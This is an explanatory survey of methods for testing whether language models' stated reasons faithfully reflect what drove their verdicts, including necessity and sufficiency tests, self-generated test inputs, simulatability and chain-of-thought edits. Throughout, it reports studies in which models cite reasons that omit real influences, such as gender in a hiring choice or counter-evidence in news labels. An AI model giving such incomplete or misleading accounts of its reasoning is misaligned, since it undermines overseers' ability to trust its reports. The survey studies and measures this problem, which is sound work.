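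DeYoung and colleagues used a set of reading questions called MultiRC to compare two ways of choosing highlights. One used the classifier's attention weights, which are internal numbers that control how it combines information from different words. The other used LIME, which estimates each word's importance from the classifier's answers to altered texts. The attention highlights were more plausible, in that they agreed better with those that people had marked (0.244 against 0.208, where 1 is perfect). But they were less faithful, in that removing them lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.21 for LIME's words and 0.03 for random words.

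Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to hate speech in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But it shouldn't be sufficient, or every mention of women would count as hateful. To test a word, they replaced either it or the words around it with text written by a small language model. They trained that model only on harmless text, because otherwise it might have written something hateful around a word like "Muslims", making the word seem sufficient when the new text had caused the verdict.

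For one of the six classifiers tested, the sufficiency score in hateful sentences was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". The high score for "Muslims" predicted a mistake on harmless sentences. The classifier wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, compared with 2% of those about women.

Low necessity was a sign of a different problem. A classifier trained to detect abuse in general had the lowest necessity for "women", at 0.54. It also flagged 37% of a set of complaints about objects, which included "I really can't stand cauliflower".

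A single importance score can hide such differences. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in two of the classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37. The word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the first classifier, which wrongly flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, and 0.41 in the second, which wrongly flagged 22%.

### Financial advisors and risky prompts

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY applied these tests to the reasons language models give for their own verdicts. They used two tasks with invented data.

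In the first task, a model read a client's profile and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. The 100 profiles each had 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets. In the second task, a model scored a prompt's risk from 1 to 5. Each of the 100 prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) or a request for illegal advice.

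In both tasks the model also ranked the three factors that had most influenced its verdict, choosing them from a fixed list. When the researchers asked again, the answer changed in about nine out of ten positions in the ranking if models used their own words, but in fewer than one in four if they chose from fixed names.

To measure whether a factor was necessary, Pawar and colleagues changed it, submitted the changed input three times and counted how often the verdict changed. They replaced the value of a client's field with a very different valid one, which they call *contrast substitution*, and they deleted risky passages. To measure whether a factor was sufficient, they kept one field and replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]", or kept only one risky passage and the ordinary request. They then counted how often the model gave its original verdict. They ran the same tests on factors that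 the model hadn't cited.

If a model ranks its reasons well, the first factor should have the highest score and the third the lowest. The table gives the average rank correlation for each model setting. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the average for a random order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Model setting | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
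|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
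| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

The models' rankings contain some information about what influenced them, but not a lot. Misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain this, because the prompt told the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether the factor alone would decide it. Four other prompts, including one that asked the model to criticise and revise its explanation, did not consistently improve the results.

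The models also left out factors that scored higher than some they cited. In the advisor task, at least one uncited factor outscored the weakest cited factor in 57.6% of cases for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. In the risk task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

Those percentages make the advisor explanations look worse than they are. A client profile has 15 uncited fields, and the highest of 15 scores will often beat the lowest of three, especially when each score comes from only three trials. A prompt with four risky passages usually has only one uncited passage. Still, the highest-scoring uncited field in the advisor task averaged 0.698 for necessity, close to the 0.731 of the field that models ranked first and well above the 0.482 of the one they ranked third.

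Asking for longer lists may not solve this. In a small trial, GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked every factor in 40 cases from each task. In 55% of the advisor cases, a factor ranked below third had a higher necessity score than at least one of the top three.

### More reasoning, fewer omissions

When GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer, it less often left out a factor that was more sufficient for its verdict than the least sufficient one it cited. In the advisor task, the share of cases with such an omission fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%.

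Longer reasoning could reduce omissions by helping the model know what it relied on, or by making it weigh more fields together. Pawar and colleagues count an omission only if the uncited factor scores strictly higher, so if no single field could reproduce the model's choice, the scores would tie at zero and the omissions would disappear. The order of the cited factors didn't steadily improve. Its correlation with necessity in the advisor task rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

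### What the scores leave uncertain

The sufficiency scores need a baseline. When 17 of the 18 fields are unknown, a model may choose a default advisor regardless of the remaining field. If that advisor was also its original choice, the remaining field will look sufficient. Submitting a profile with all 18 fields unknown would show how often this happens, but Pawar and colleagues don't report such a test.

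They do report something close to a baseline for necessity in the risk task. They replaced a risky passage with another example of the same kind of risk, using Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and counted any change in the risk score, even from 4 to 5. The score changed about 31% of the time for the top-ranked factor, 33% for the second and 31% for the third. Across all eight settings, deleting the third-ranked risk changed the score only 22% of the time. Some of the new passages may have been milder or worse than the old ones, and the two figures for the third-ranked risk cover different sets of models, so they aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that much of the measured necessity of lower-ranked risks is just sensitivity to wording.

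Pawar and colleagues also compare sets of factors. In the advisor task, the three cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584, and the three highest-scoring uncited factors averaged 0.561. These figures average the scores of single factors. They don't measure the joint necessity or joint sufficiency of either set, so they don't establish that the two sets matter about equally.

A client might be 68 and want a steady retirement income. If you change either fact alone, the other may still lead the model to the same retirement specialist, so both facts could score zero for necessity even though together they determined the choice. You would have to change both at once to see their effect. To test whether the three cited factors were jointly sufficient, you would keep all three and hide the other 15.

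### Removing everything the model didn't cite

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same edit in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, but they use it to repair explanations. They call an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that didn't.

An earlier experiment on GPT-3.5 illustrates incomplete explanations. The model had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. It often cited skills and age in its explanations, but never gender.

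Luo and colleagues' remedy is to make the answer fit the explanation:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the facts in the question, checks which ones the explanation credits and deletes the rest.
3. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and this becomes the final answer.

A model that didn't mention gender now has to choose without that information. If its answer changes, this also shows that the facts it cited weren't jointly sufficient for the first answer.

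They tried this on 100 questions designed to bring out social biases. In one, two women are on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and takes notes, and the other has blonde hair and answers questions confidently. The model has to choose which of them knew the material. For each fact in a question, the researchers compared how much changing it shifted the answers with how often the model credited it in its explanations. For Google's Gemma-4-12B, the correlation rose from 0.622 to 0.819. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 0.733 to 0.803, and the number of influential facts missing from the explanations fell from 12 to 6. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gains in correlation could be smaller than they look.

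The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved, from 0.780 to 0.786. Its explanations cited different facts each time it answered the same question, so the method deleted different facts each time and created new hidden influences while removing old ones. Results were also mixed on Mayne and colleagues' measure of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to edited questions. Gemma's score rose from 0.102 to 0.134, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.054 to 0.041.

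The method can't fix an unsound explanation, because a fact that the model cited but didn't use stays in the question. It also treats facts as separable, but deleting one can change what the others mean.

### Evidence against the verdict

Models also tend to leave out evidence that counts against their verdict. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 classify film reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries and explain each label. Patil trained simple word-counting classifiers on the same tasks to find which words in each text supported a label and which contradicted it.

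On news stories that DeepSeek-R1 had labeled correctly, its explanations mentioned about 53% of the top supporting words and 15% of the top contradicting ones. When its label was wrong, the figures were 47% and 25%. The percentage was higher for supporting words in every comparison except one, which involved wrongly labeled film reviews.

Since the words came from other classifiers, this doesn't show what influenced DeepSeek-R1. Patil therefore deleted words from the news stories and ran the model again. Its accuracy was 85.4% with random words removed, 84.8% without the supporting words and 87.7% without the contradicting ones. The contradicting words apparently affected its labels. However, Patil chose them based on the simple classifier's prediction, so deleting them pushed each story towards that prediction. If the classifier was often right where DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, accuracy would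 rise for that reason.

A leave-one-out test usually won't detect counter-evidence that the stated reasons omit. If a model judges a comment toxic despite a hint that the speaker is joking, deleting the hint only makes the verdict firmer. You could see the hint's effect in the model's probabilities, or by strengthening the hint until the verdict changes.

### Starting from the behaviour instead of the list

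The tests so far start with factors that someone has already listed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start with odd behaviour and search for its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. After the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", with the code otherwise unchanged, the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, which shows that it had relied on what the original names suggested.

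A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, finds such behaviour and tries 5 to 15 edits to the input to explain it, which costs about $1 to $2 per case. It sometimes finds causes few people would think of. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When this was changed to "I love being accepted", the model kept the story a comedy.

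Karvonen and colleagues count a claim that an edit matters as true only if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false only if the change was at most 15. They exclude the cases in between. They also filter out unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit.

The researchers used thousands of these results to check whether anything could replace the experiment. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't improve Claude's predictions. The tools usually picked up both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them.

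Training was more successful. Two Qwen models learned to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8. But in a separate test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, once each model had trained on the same data, it predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. This suggests that the trained models had learned general patterns and weren't using private knowledge of their own workings. If you can edit the input, running the model on the edited version is still a better way to find the effect than asking for a prediction.

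### Inputs unlike anything the model normally sees

The main objection to these tests is that the verdict may change because the edited input is strange, rather than because information is missing. A comment reduced to one word, or a client record with 17 unknown fields, may be unlike anything in the model's training.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, partly reject this version of the objection. If you replace a word and a particular model's verdict changes, the replacement caused the change. The problem is that people take the result to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence. A model has learned nothing about kinds of input that were missing from its training, and its response to them may depend on chance, such as the random numbers used to start its training.

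They imagine a classifier that has learned to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, you replace it with a blank. The classifier has never seen a blank in this task, so its output for one is arbitrary, and every importance score depends on that output.

Their solution is to add texts with most of their words removed to the training data. This lowered their classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also changed the test results substantially, with the best comprehensiveness score falling from 73 to 48 points on one set of yes/no questions and the best sufficiency score rising from −2 to 14 on a set of sentence pairs. The negative score means that a few well-chosen words made the ordinary classifier more confident than the full text did, which is hard to interpret as a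 sign that those words were good evidence.

Outsiders can't retrain Claude or GPT-5.4 this way. Large language models have probably seen plenty of half-empty forms, so the problem may be less serious for them, but that's a guess. Natural-looking replacements can cause problems too. Hase and colleagues compared ways of removing words and found that averaging over likely substitutes often lowered ordinary classifiers' accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did, possibly because a likely substitute adds evidence of its own.

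Contrast substitution answers the objection in part. By giving the client a different valid age instead of an unknown one, Pawar and colleagues keep the form complete. They checked both methods on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5:

| Position in the model's list | Necessity with a contrasting value | Necessity with "[UNKNOWN]" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.615 | 0.531 |
| Second | 0.438 | 0.335 |
| Third | 0.322 | 0.254 |

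Necessity decreases down the list with either method, so the pattern isn't just a reaction to blanks. The sizes do depend on the method, though, and a contrasting value can add a reason as well as remove one. Changing a client's age from 30 to 80 removes a reason to choose an advisor for young professionals and adds a reason to choose a retirement specialist. A new verdict might be due to the added reason.

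Each value can also be valid while the profile makes no sense. Pawar and colleagues change investible assets and net worth separately, so a client could end up with far more money to invest than they own. Contrast substitution helps only with necessity. The sufficiency scores still come from profiles that are almost entirely blank. You could avoid this by judging sufficiency over newly generated, complete inputs.

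## Checking the same reason on other inputs

If a reason is enough for a verdict, other inputs it applies to should get the same verdict. A model that calls one comment toxic because it contains a threat should also call other threatening comments toxic. To check this, you collect comments that contain threats and submit them to the model. Each test input is a complete comment, so you don't have to blank anything out.

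Checking a reason on other inputs is stricter than the keep-one-in test, because a reason can be individually sufficient in one comment and still fail on others. In "I'm going to break your legs", the threat alone may be enough for the model to call the comment toxic. But a threat in another comment may be a joke or a line from a play, and the model may rightly call that comment non-toxic.

### Consistency and sufficiency

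*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two properties that an explanation should have. Its example is a classifier that labels a photo "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra".

- *Consistency*: other photos with the explanation "contains a zebra" should also get the label "savannah".
- *Sufficiency*: every other photo that contains a zebra should get the label "savannah", even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

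Both are matters of degree. Write f(x) for the verdict on input x and e(x) for its explanation, and draw another input x′ at random. Then

consistency = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)

sufficiency = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′

Suppose 50 comments contain a threat. A model calls 40 of them toxic and gives the threat as its reason. It calls the other 10 non-toxic, saying that the speaker is joking. The consistency of "it contains a threat" is 1, because all 40 comments for which the model gave that reason got the same verdict. Its sufficiency is 0.8, because the model called only 40 of the 50 comments containing a threat toxic.

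Consistency isn't much use for free text, because a model rarely words two explanations identically. If the explanation for every comment is worded differently, each one is compared only with itself and scores 1. Sufficiency avoids this problem, but someone has to decide whether a reason applies to a new input, which is easy for zebras and harder for "the tone is hostile".

An explanation can also get a perfect sufficiency score by quoting the whole comment, since it then applies to no other comment. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that you can't verify explanations from the outside unless they compress the inputs, which roughly means that a few explanations cover many inputs.

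The scores also depend on which inputs you draw. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to ignore marsupials when explaining an animal recogniser used in North America, but not one used in Australia.

### Why sufficiency depends on the inputs

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extend sufficiency to explanations in free text. Their condition is that the explanation alone should give the same distribution of verdicts as the original input. In symbols, an explanation e is sufficient for an input x if, for every verdict y,

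P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x′) × D(x′ | e)

P(y | x) is the probability that the model returns y for x. The sum is over all inputs x′ that could have the same explanation e, and D(x′ | e) is how common x′ is among those inputs.

They prove that if the output varies among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. In symbols, suppose an explanation e fits both inputs x₁ and x₂, and P(y | x₁) ≠ P(y | x₂) for some verdict y. Then there are distributions D and D′ such that e is sufficient for x₁ under D but not under D′.

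Two comments are enough to see why. The reason "the speaker says he'll kill the other person" fits both of these:

- "I know where you live and I'm going to kill you."
- "I'm going to kill you if you finish those biscuits."

Suppose the model always calls the comment about the address toxic and always calls the one about biscuits non-toxic. Let d be the share of the address comment among comments that fit the reason. If you know only the reason, the probability of a toxic verdict is

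d × 1 + (1 − d) × 0 = d

For the address comment itself, the probability is 1, so the reason is sufficient only if d = 1. That might be true in a queue of death threats reported to the police. In a family's group chat, d might be close to 0, and you could infer very little about the verdict from the same reason.

The proof also holds when the model is uncertain. If the model calls the two comments toxic with probabilities p and q, the condition is d × p + (1 − d) × q = p, which simplifies to (1 − d) × (q − p) = 0. This requires d = 1 unless p and q are equal, in which case every d satisfies it and the choice of inputs makes no difference.

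Because the condition compares averages, a reason can also meet it by accident. Suppose a model calls a borderline comment toxic half the time. Among the other comments that fit its reason, there are some it always calls toxic and an equal number it never does. The averages match, even though each verdict depends on something the reason leaves out. You can catch this by looking at the verdicts for each comment separately.

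### Letting the model write the test inputs

With highlighted words, the comparison covers other inputs that contain the same words. A free-text reason doesn't define such a set, so Nguyen and colleagues have the model supply it. Their measure, *self-consistent sufficiency* or SCSuff, works like this:

1. The model judges the original input.
2. It explains its verdict.
3. Given the explanation, it writes alternative inputs that would fit it.
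4. It judges each alternative with the same prompt as in step 1.
5. The researchers compare the distribution of these verdicts with the original one.

If the model's reason is that the Indiana Jones line is a common idiom, it might generate "We're going to kick ass in the final" and classify it as non-toxic, but generate "Do us all a favour and kick the bucket", which also uses a common idiom, and classify it as toxic. By the model's own verdicts, using a common idiom would then not be sufficient to make a line non-toxic.

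Many earlier tests check for one influence that the researcher has planted. For example, you ask what 3! equals, suggest that the answer is 3, and see whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the suggestion. Such tests miss any influence that nobody thought to plant. SCSuff doesn't require guessing the influence in advance, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it agreed with targeted tests where they could run both.

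The models' explanations were generally insufficient. Their sufficiency scores correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy and output entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An earlier abstract, *Sufficiency is Relative*, described the scores as uncorrelated with all three. Either way, you can't expect a larger or more accurate model to give more sufficient explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, at the final token. A monitor might use these states to flag doubtful explanations without generating new inputs. The model may still be unable to report which of its explanations are insufficient, because information in the hidden states may never reach the output.

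### Are the model's own test inputs any good?

The obvious weakness of SCSuff is that the same model writes and judges the test inputs. Given the reason "it contains a threat", the model might write ten blunt threats and no joking ones, then call all ten toxic. By the theorem, this choice of inputs can decide the result.

Nguyen and colleagues respond that explanations are insufficient "even in this favorable setting". If a model gives inconsistent verdicts on inputs it wrote to fit its own explanation, easy inputs can't explain the failure, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. They also show that sufficiency can change with the input distribution, so reports of a score should state where the inputs came from.

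That addresses the worry about easy inputs better than the worry about bad ones. A weak model could write a comment to which its reason doesn't apply, and a different verdict on that comment wouldn't be evidence against the reason. It would help if people or a second model checked that the reason applies to each new input.

Scores could also be lower because people leave obvious conditions out of their reasons. Someone who says "it's only an idiom" assumes that the rest of the comment is harmless. If the model writes a comment with both an idiom and a slur, the reason fails the test, even though it would have misled few readers.

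Models may not write such inputs well. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models can't reliably describe good scenarios in which they would have decided differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at writing edits that change their own verdicts. However, one way of prompting for these edits made them smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but also less faithful, so you can't choose good test inputs just by picking the ones that look sensible.

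### The same evidence for opposite verdicts

You can also ask the model to defend the opposite verdict on the same input. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 cited the amount of positive language in a hotel review both when asked why the review was truthful and when asked why it was deceptive. Each explanation sounds fine by itself, but evidence that fits both verdicts equally well can't explain why a model chose one of them.

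Their measure, PEX (for "prediction-explanation consistency"), is based on how much the explanation changes the odds of the verdict:

PEX = log odds of the verdict with the explanation − log odds without it

Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.8, so the odds are 4 to 1. Adding the explanation to the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The score, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.81. If the probability falls to 0.6 instead, the score is about −0.98. Zhao and Daumé count an explanation as consistent if it scores above 2 and inconsistent if it scores below 0.

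They tested three small open-weight models on hotel and product reviews, some of them fake. The models initially performed close to chance, so the researchers first trained them on the task until they reached F1 scores of 93 to 94%. Even then, 85.6% of Mistral-7B's explanations were inconsistent, as were 75.4% of Llama-2-13B's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5-9B's.

Those figures may be too high. A model trained to be this accurate is probably very confident before it sees any explanation, and almost any added text could make it less confident. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 scores −1.65, even though the verdict is unchanged and still nearly certain. Zhao and Daumé tried three prompt formats, which ranked the explanations in moderately similar orders, but that doesn't show whether zero is the right cutoff. Adding an irrelevant paragraph instead of an explanation would show how much of the drop comes from extra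 text.

The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves more consistently. For each review, a model wrote 80 explanations, which they ranked by PEX. They used pairs of high- and low-scoring explanations for *direct preference optimization*, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair and less likely to produce the other. The average score rose for every model on both kinds of review. For Llama-2 on hotel reviews, it rose from −3.9 to 2.7. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, the average was still below zero after training.

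PEX gives high scores to explanations that make the model more likely to give its verdict, whether or not they describe how it reached that verdict. Zhao and Daumé therefore also trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 of the original model's verdicts, with or without explanations, and tested how well it predicted the original model's verdicts on new reviews. For Yi-1.5 on product reviews, the student's F1 score was 67.8% with verdicts alone, 75.5% with ordinary explanations and 85.2% with the more consistent ones. This 9.7-point gain from more consistent explanations was the largest they found, and the smallest was 1.5 points.

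The student may have learned how to spot fake reviews, though, rather than how the original model spots them. The original model was right most of the time, so the check can't easily distinguish the two.

### Predicting verdicts from reasons

The student test measures *simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's verdicts on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question. It predicts the first model's answer to the related question twice, without the explanation and then with it. The score is

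gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, so the gain is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues avoid the main weakness of SCSuff by using real records as the related questions. For most of their seven datasets, they paired records that differ in at most two features. Two employees, for example, might differ only in their commute and whether they work overtime. When they tried generating altered records for breast cancer patients, some made no medical sense. Their approach needs data in columns, though, and comments are free text. For a dataset without columns, they had to use generated questions too.

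Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on traffic dilemmas. In about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Bigger models had higher gains in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model's answers vary between runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall.

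Predictors might improve with any sensible explanation of the answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
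| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The difference is consistent but small, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Other models' explanations produced 88 to 95% of the gain, so an outsider could have supplied most of the information that helped the predictors.

### What the predictor brings to the task

A predictor can also do well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text classification, using examples chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Given only the task description and the label names, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations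 raised most predictors' scores only slightly.

Hiding the label names doesn't solve the problem. Poché and colleagues replaced them with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, then tried a dummy explanation that linked Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real explanation of its kind, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a dummy like this in any such test and using more examples where the classifier is wrong.

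The choice of altered questions also affects the results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) changed yes/no questions in several ways, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Explanations improved a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one needed less help. The most useful kind of alteration also differed between the two predictors. Results were less stable when a language model altered the questions freely than when the alterations followed fixed rules.

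The kind of explanation can matter even more. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a predictor saw a passage, a model's answer to one question about it, and an explanation, then predicted the model's answer to another question. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

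| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A separate method found the influential sentences and words by altering the passage and seeing what changed. Pointing to one such sentence helped the predictor far more than the reasons the model wrote after answering, which are the kind this report is about. But in the yes/no study, reasons written afterwards were about as useful as step-by-step reasoning, so the ranking may depend on the task. Step-by-step reasoning also contains a lot of information about the passage itself. Llama's reasoning still added 18.2 points on average when the predictor used it to predict the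 other two models' answers.

These tests mostly treat an explanation as a whole, but a list of reasons usually doesn't show how the reasons combine. An observer who reads "it contains a slur and a threat" can't tell whether the verdict would be the same without the slur. To test one reason, you could show the predictor that reason alone and compare its accuracy with its accuracy when it sees the full list. Hong and Roth did something similar with influential sentences. One sentence added 13.8 points on average and three added 16.9, so one sentence provided most of the benefit.

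## Removing one reason from the model's written reasoning

Editing a list of reasons that the model wrote after its verdict, as in the Indiana Jones example, can't change that verdict. In Hong and Roth's experiments, the model writes its step-by-step reasoning first and reads it while producing the verdict, so you can leave the comment alone, edit the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers call this kind of reasoning a *chain of thought* and usually treat each sentence as one step.

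Suppose a model writes this about a comment:

1. The third word is a slur.
2. The speaker also threatens to break her legs.
3. Nothing suggests that he's joking.
4. So the comment is toxic.

You can test step 2 in several ways, which estimate different things:

| Edit | What the model does next | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everything from step 2 on (truncation) | Answers at once | What steps 2 to 4 add together |
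| Delete step 2 only | Answers at once | What step 2 adds to the other three |
| Replace step 2 with a false or neutral sentence | Answers at once, or continues from there | Whether the model uses what the step says |
| Cut everything from step 2 on and start again (resampling) | Writes new reasoning, then answers | The effect of step 2 and everything it leads to |
| Train the model to forget what step 2 says (unlearning) | Answers without reasoning | Whether the answer used that knowledge, written down or not |

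Replacing a reason with a false statement, such as "The speaker wishes her well", can add a new reason as well as remove the original, just as a contrasting age in a client's profile can. Replacing it with a neutral sentence is therefore a cleaner test.

Truncation adds no unnatural text, but it can't separate a step's effect from the effects of the steps after it. *LIFT* (2025) defines the truncation score of a step as the log probability of the answer with the full reasoning, minus its log probability with only the earlier steps. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 with all four steps and 0.6 with only step 1, the score for step 2 is ln(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41.

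### The experiments of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early versions of these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 chains of reasoning, averaging only four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one experiment, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from the part that remained. In a second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from that sentence.

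The "truncated" and "mistake added" columns below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they made the edit.

| Test | Truncated | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
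| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

A model can rely on its reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model could already answer most of the questions without it.

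Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy over having no reasoning. The benefit of reasoning therefore didn't come just from having more text to compute over. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against information being hidden in the exact wording. But the researchers had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't check whether the tests were right.

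*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a pass-or-fail version of the dots test, in which the whole chain is replaced with "..." and counts as faithful only if the answer changes. Because this removes every reason at once, it can't show which one mattered.

### The sentence that gives the answer away

Step 4 in the toxicity example needs special care because the model can copy its verdict from there. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, 300 primary-school maths problems with worked solutions. Putting errors into the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the sentence stating the answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Without that control, you might conclude that the last third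 contained the important calculations.

Garcia also gave models correct working that ended in a wrong answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters then got almost nothing right. Larger models followed the wrong answer less often, with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) doing so 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. The solutions came from the dataset, not from the models, which may treat their own reasoning differently. Even so, Garcia's recommended checks are easy to run: asking the question with no reasoning, noting where the text states the answer, and corrupting every part of the reasoning instead of just one.

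### What single removals miss

Suppose you delete step 4 and make the model answer immediately, running it 100 times in each of four conditions. The rates are invented.

| Reasoning shown | "Toxic" verdicts |
|---|---|
| Slur step and threat step | 96% |
| Slur step removed | 93% |
| Threat step removed | 91% |
| Both removed | 40% |

Removing the slur step lowers the rate by 3 points, and removing the threat step lowers it by 5. Removing both lowers it by 56, so the steps are redundant, like the slur and the threat in the argument graph. With 100 runs per condition, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, so a researcher who removed only one step at a time might report that the slur step had no effect. But when the threat step is missing, including the slur step raises the rate from 40% to 91%.

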